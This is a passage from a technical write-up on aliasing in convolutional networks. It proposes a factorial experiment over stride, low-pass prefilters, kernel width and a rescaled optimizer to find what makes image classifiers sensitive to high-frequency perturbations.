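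Two other theoretical papers cannot help separate the effect of downsampling from that of training. The results in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) hold equally for striding, max pooling and average pooling. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the ℓ1 penalty in the Fourier domain to networks with pooling layers and one ReLU, but it assumes weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights.

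### An experiment to separate the causes

Most experiments on aliasing change several things at once. Replacing max pooling with FLC changes the filter and removes a nonlinearity, and removing pooling also changes the stride. A factorial experiment would train a network for every combination of the possible causes.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Stride | 2; 1 with later kernels spread out; 1 with ordinary kernels |
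| Prefilter | None; [1, 2, 1] blur; exact low-pass filter |
| Kernel width | 3×3; full width |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent; gradient descent with rescaled Fourier coefficients |

This makes 36 combinations. Training each from five random starting points would produce 180 networks, which is practical for small networks on CIFAR-10. For each network, researchers would measure clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, and absolute sensitivity to each wave.

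Testing the effect of stride requires three settings because a stride of 2 both discards samples and makes later kernels cover more widely spaced pixels. A network with a stride of 1 and dilated later kernels keeps that spacing without discarding anything. It computes every value that the strided network does, plus the values the strided network would compute for shifted copies of the image. If it were just as sensitive to fine waves, the spacing would be responsible. A network with a stride of 1 and ordinary kernels removes both effects, but its kernels also cover less of the image.

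The main comparison is how much the low-pass prefilter helps with and without a stride. If high-frequency perturbations do harm through aliasing, the filter should reduce sensitivity to them much more when the layer downsamples. If the filter helps just as much at stride 1, it works by removing fine detail, and aliasing isn't needed to explain the benefit.

The rescaled optimizer would test the account based on Lemma 1. It would divide the gradient at each frequency by the prefilter's squared response, so that a blur no longer slows learning at high frequencies. If this removed the low-frequency preference of blurred networks, slow learning would have caused that preference. Otherwise, the cause would more likely be lost information or the penalty on weights. Comparing kernel widths would show whether the high-frequency attacks that Ortega Caro and colleagues found with small kernels become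 more common when a stride follows.

All the networks should have similar clean accuracy, since a network that has learned less may also be less sensitive. Nonlinearities would still cause some aliasing at stride 1, so linear networks would be a sensible starting point. For linear networks with full-width kernels and no prefilter, the alias-group penalty gives a precise prediction. Under gradient descent, a two-layer network with stride 2 should learn a predictor that uses few alias groups but several waves within each, while the same network with stride 1 should use few waves overall. Researchers could check this from the weights, without attacking the network.
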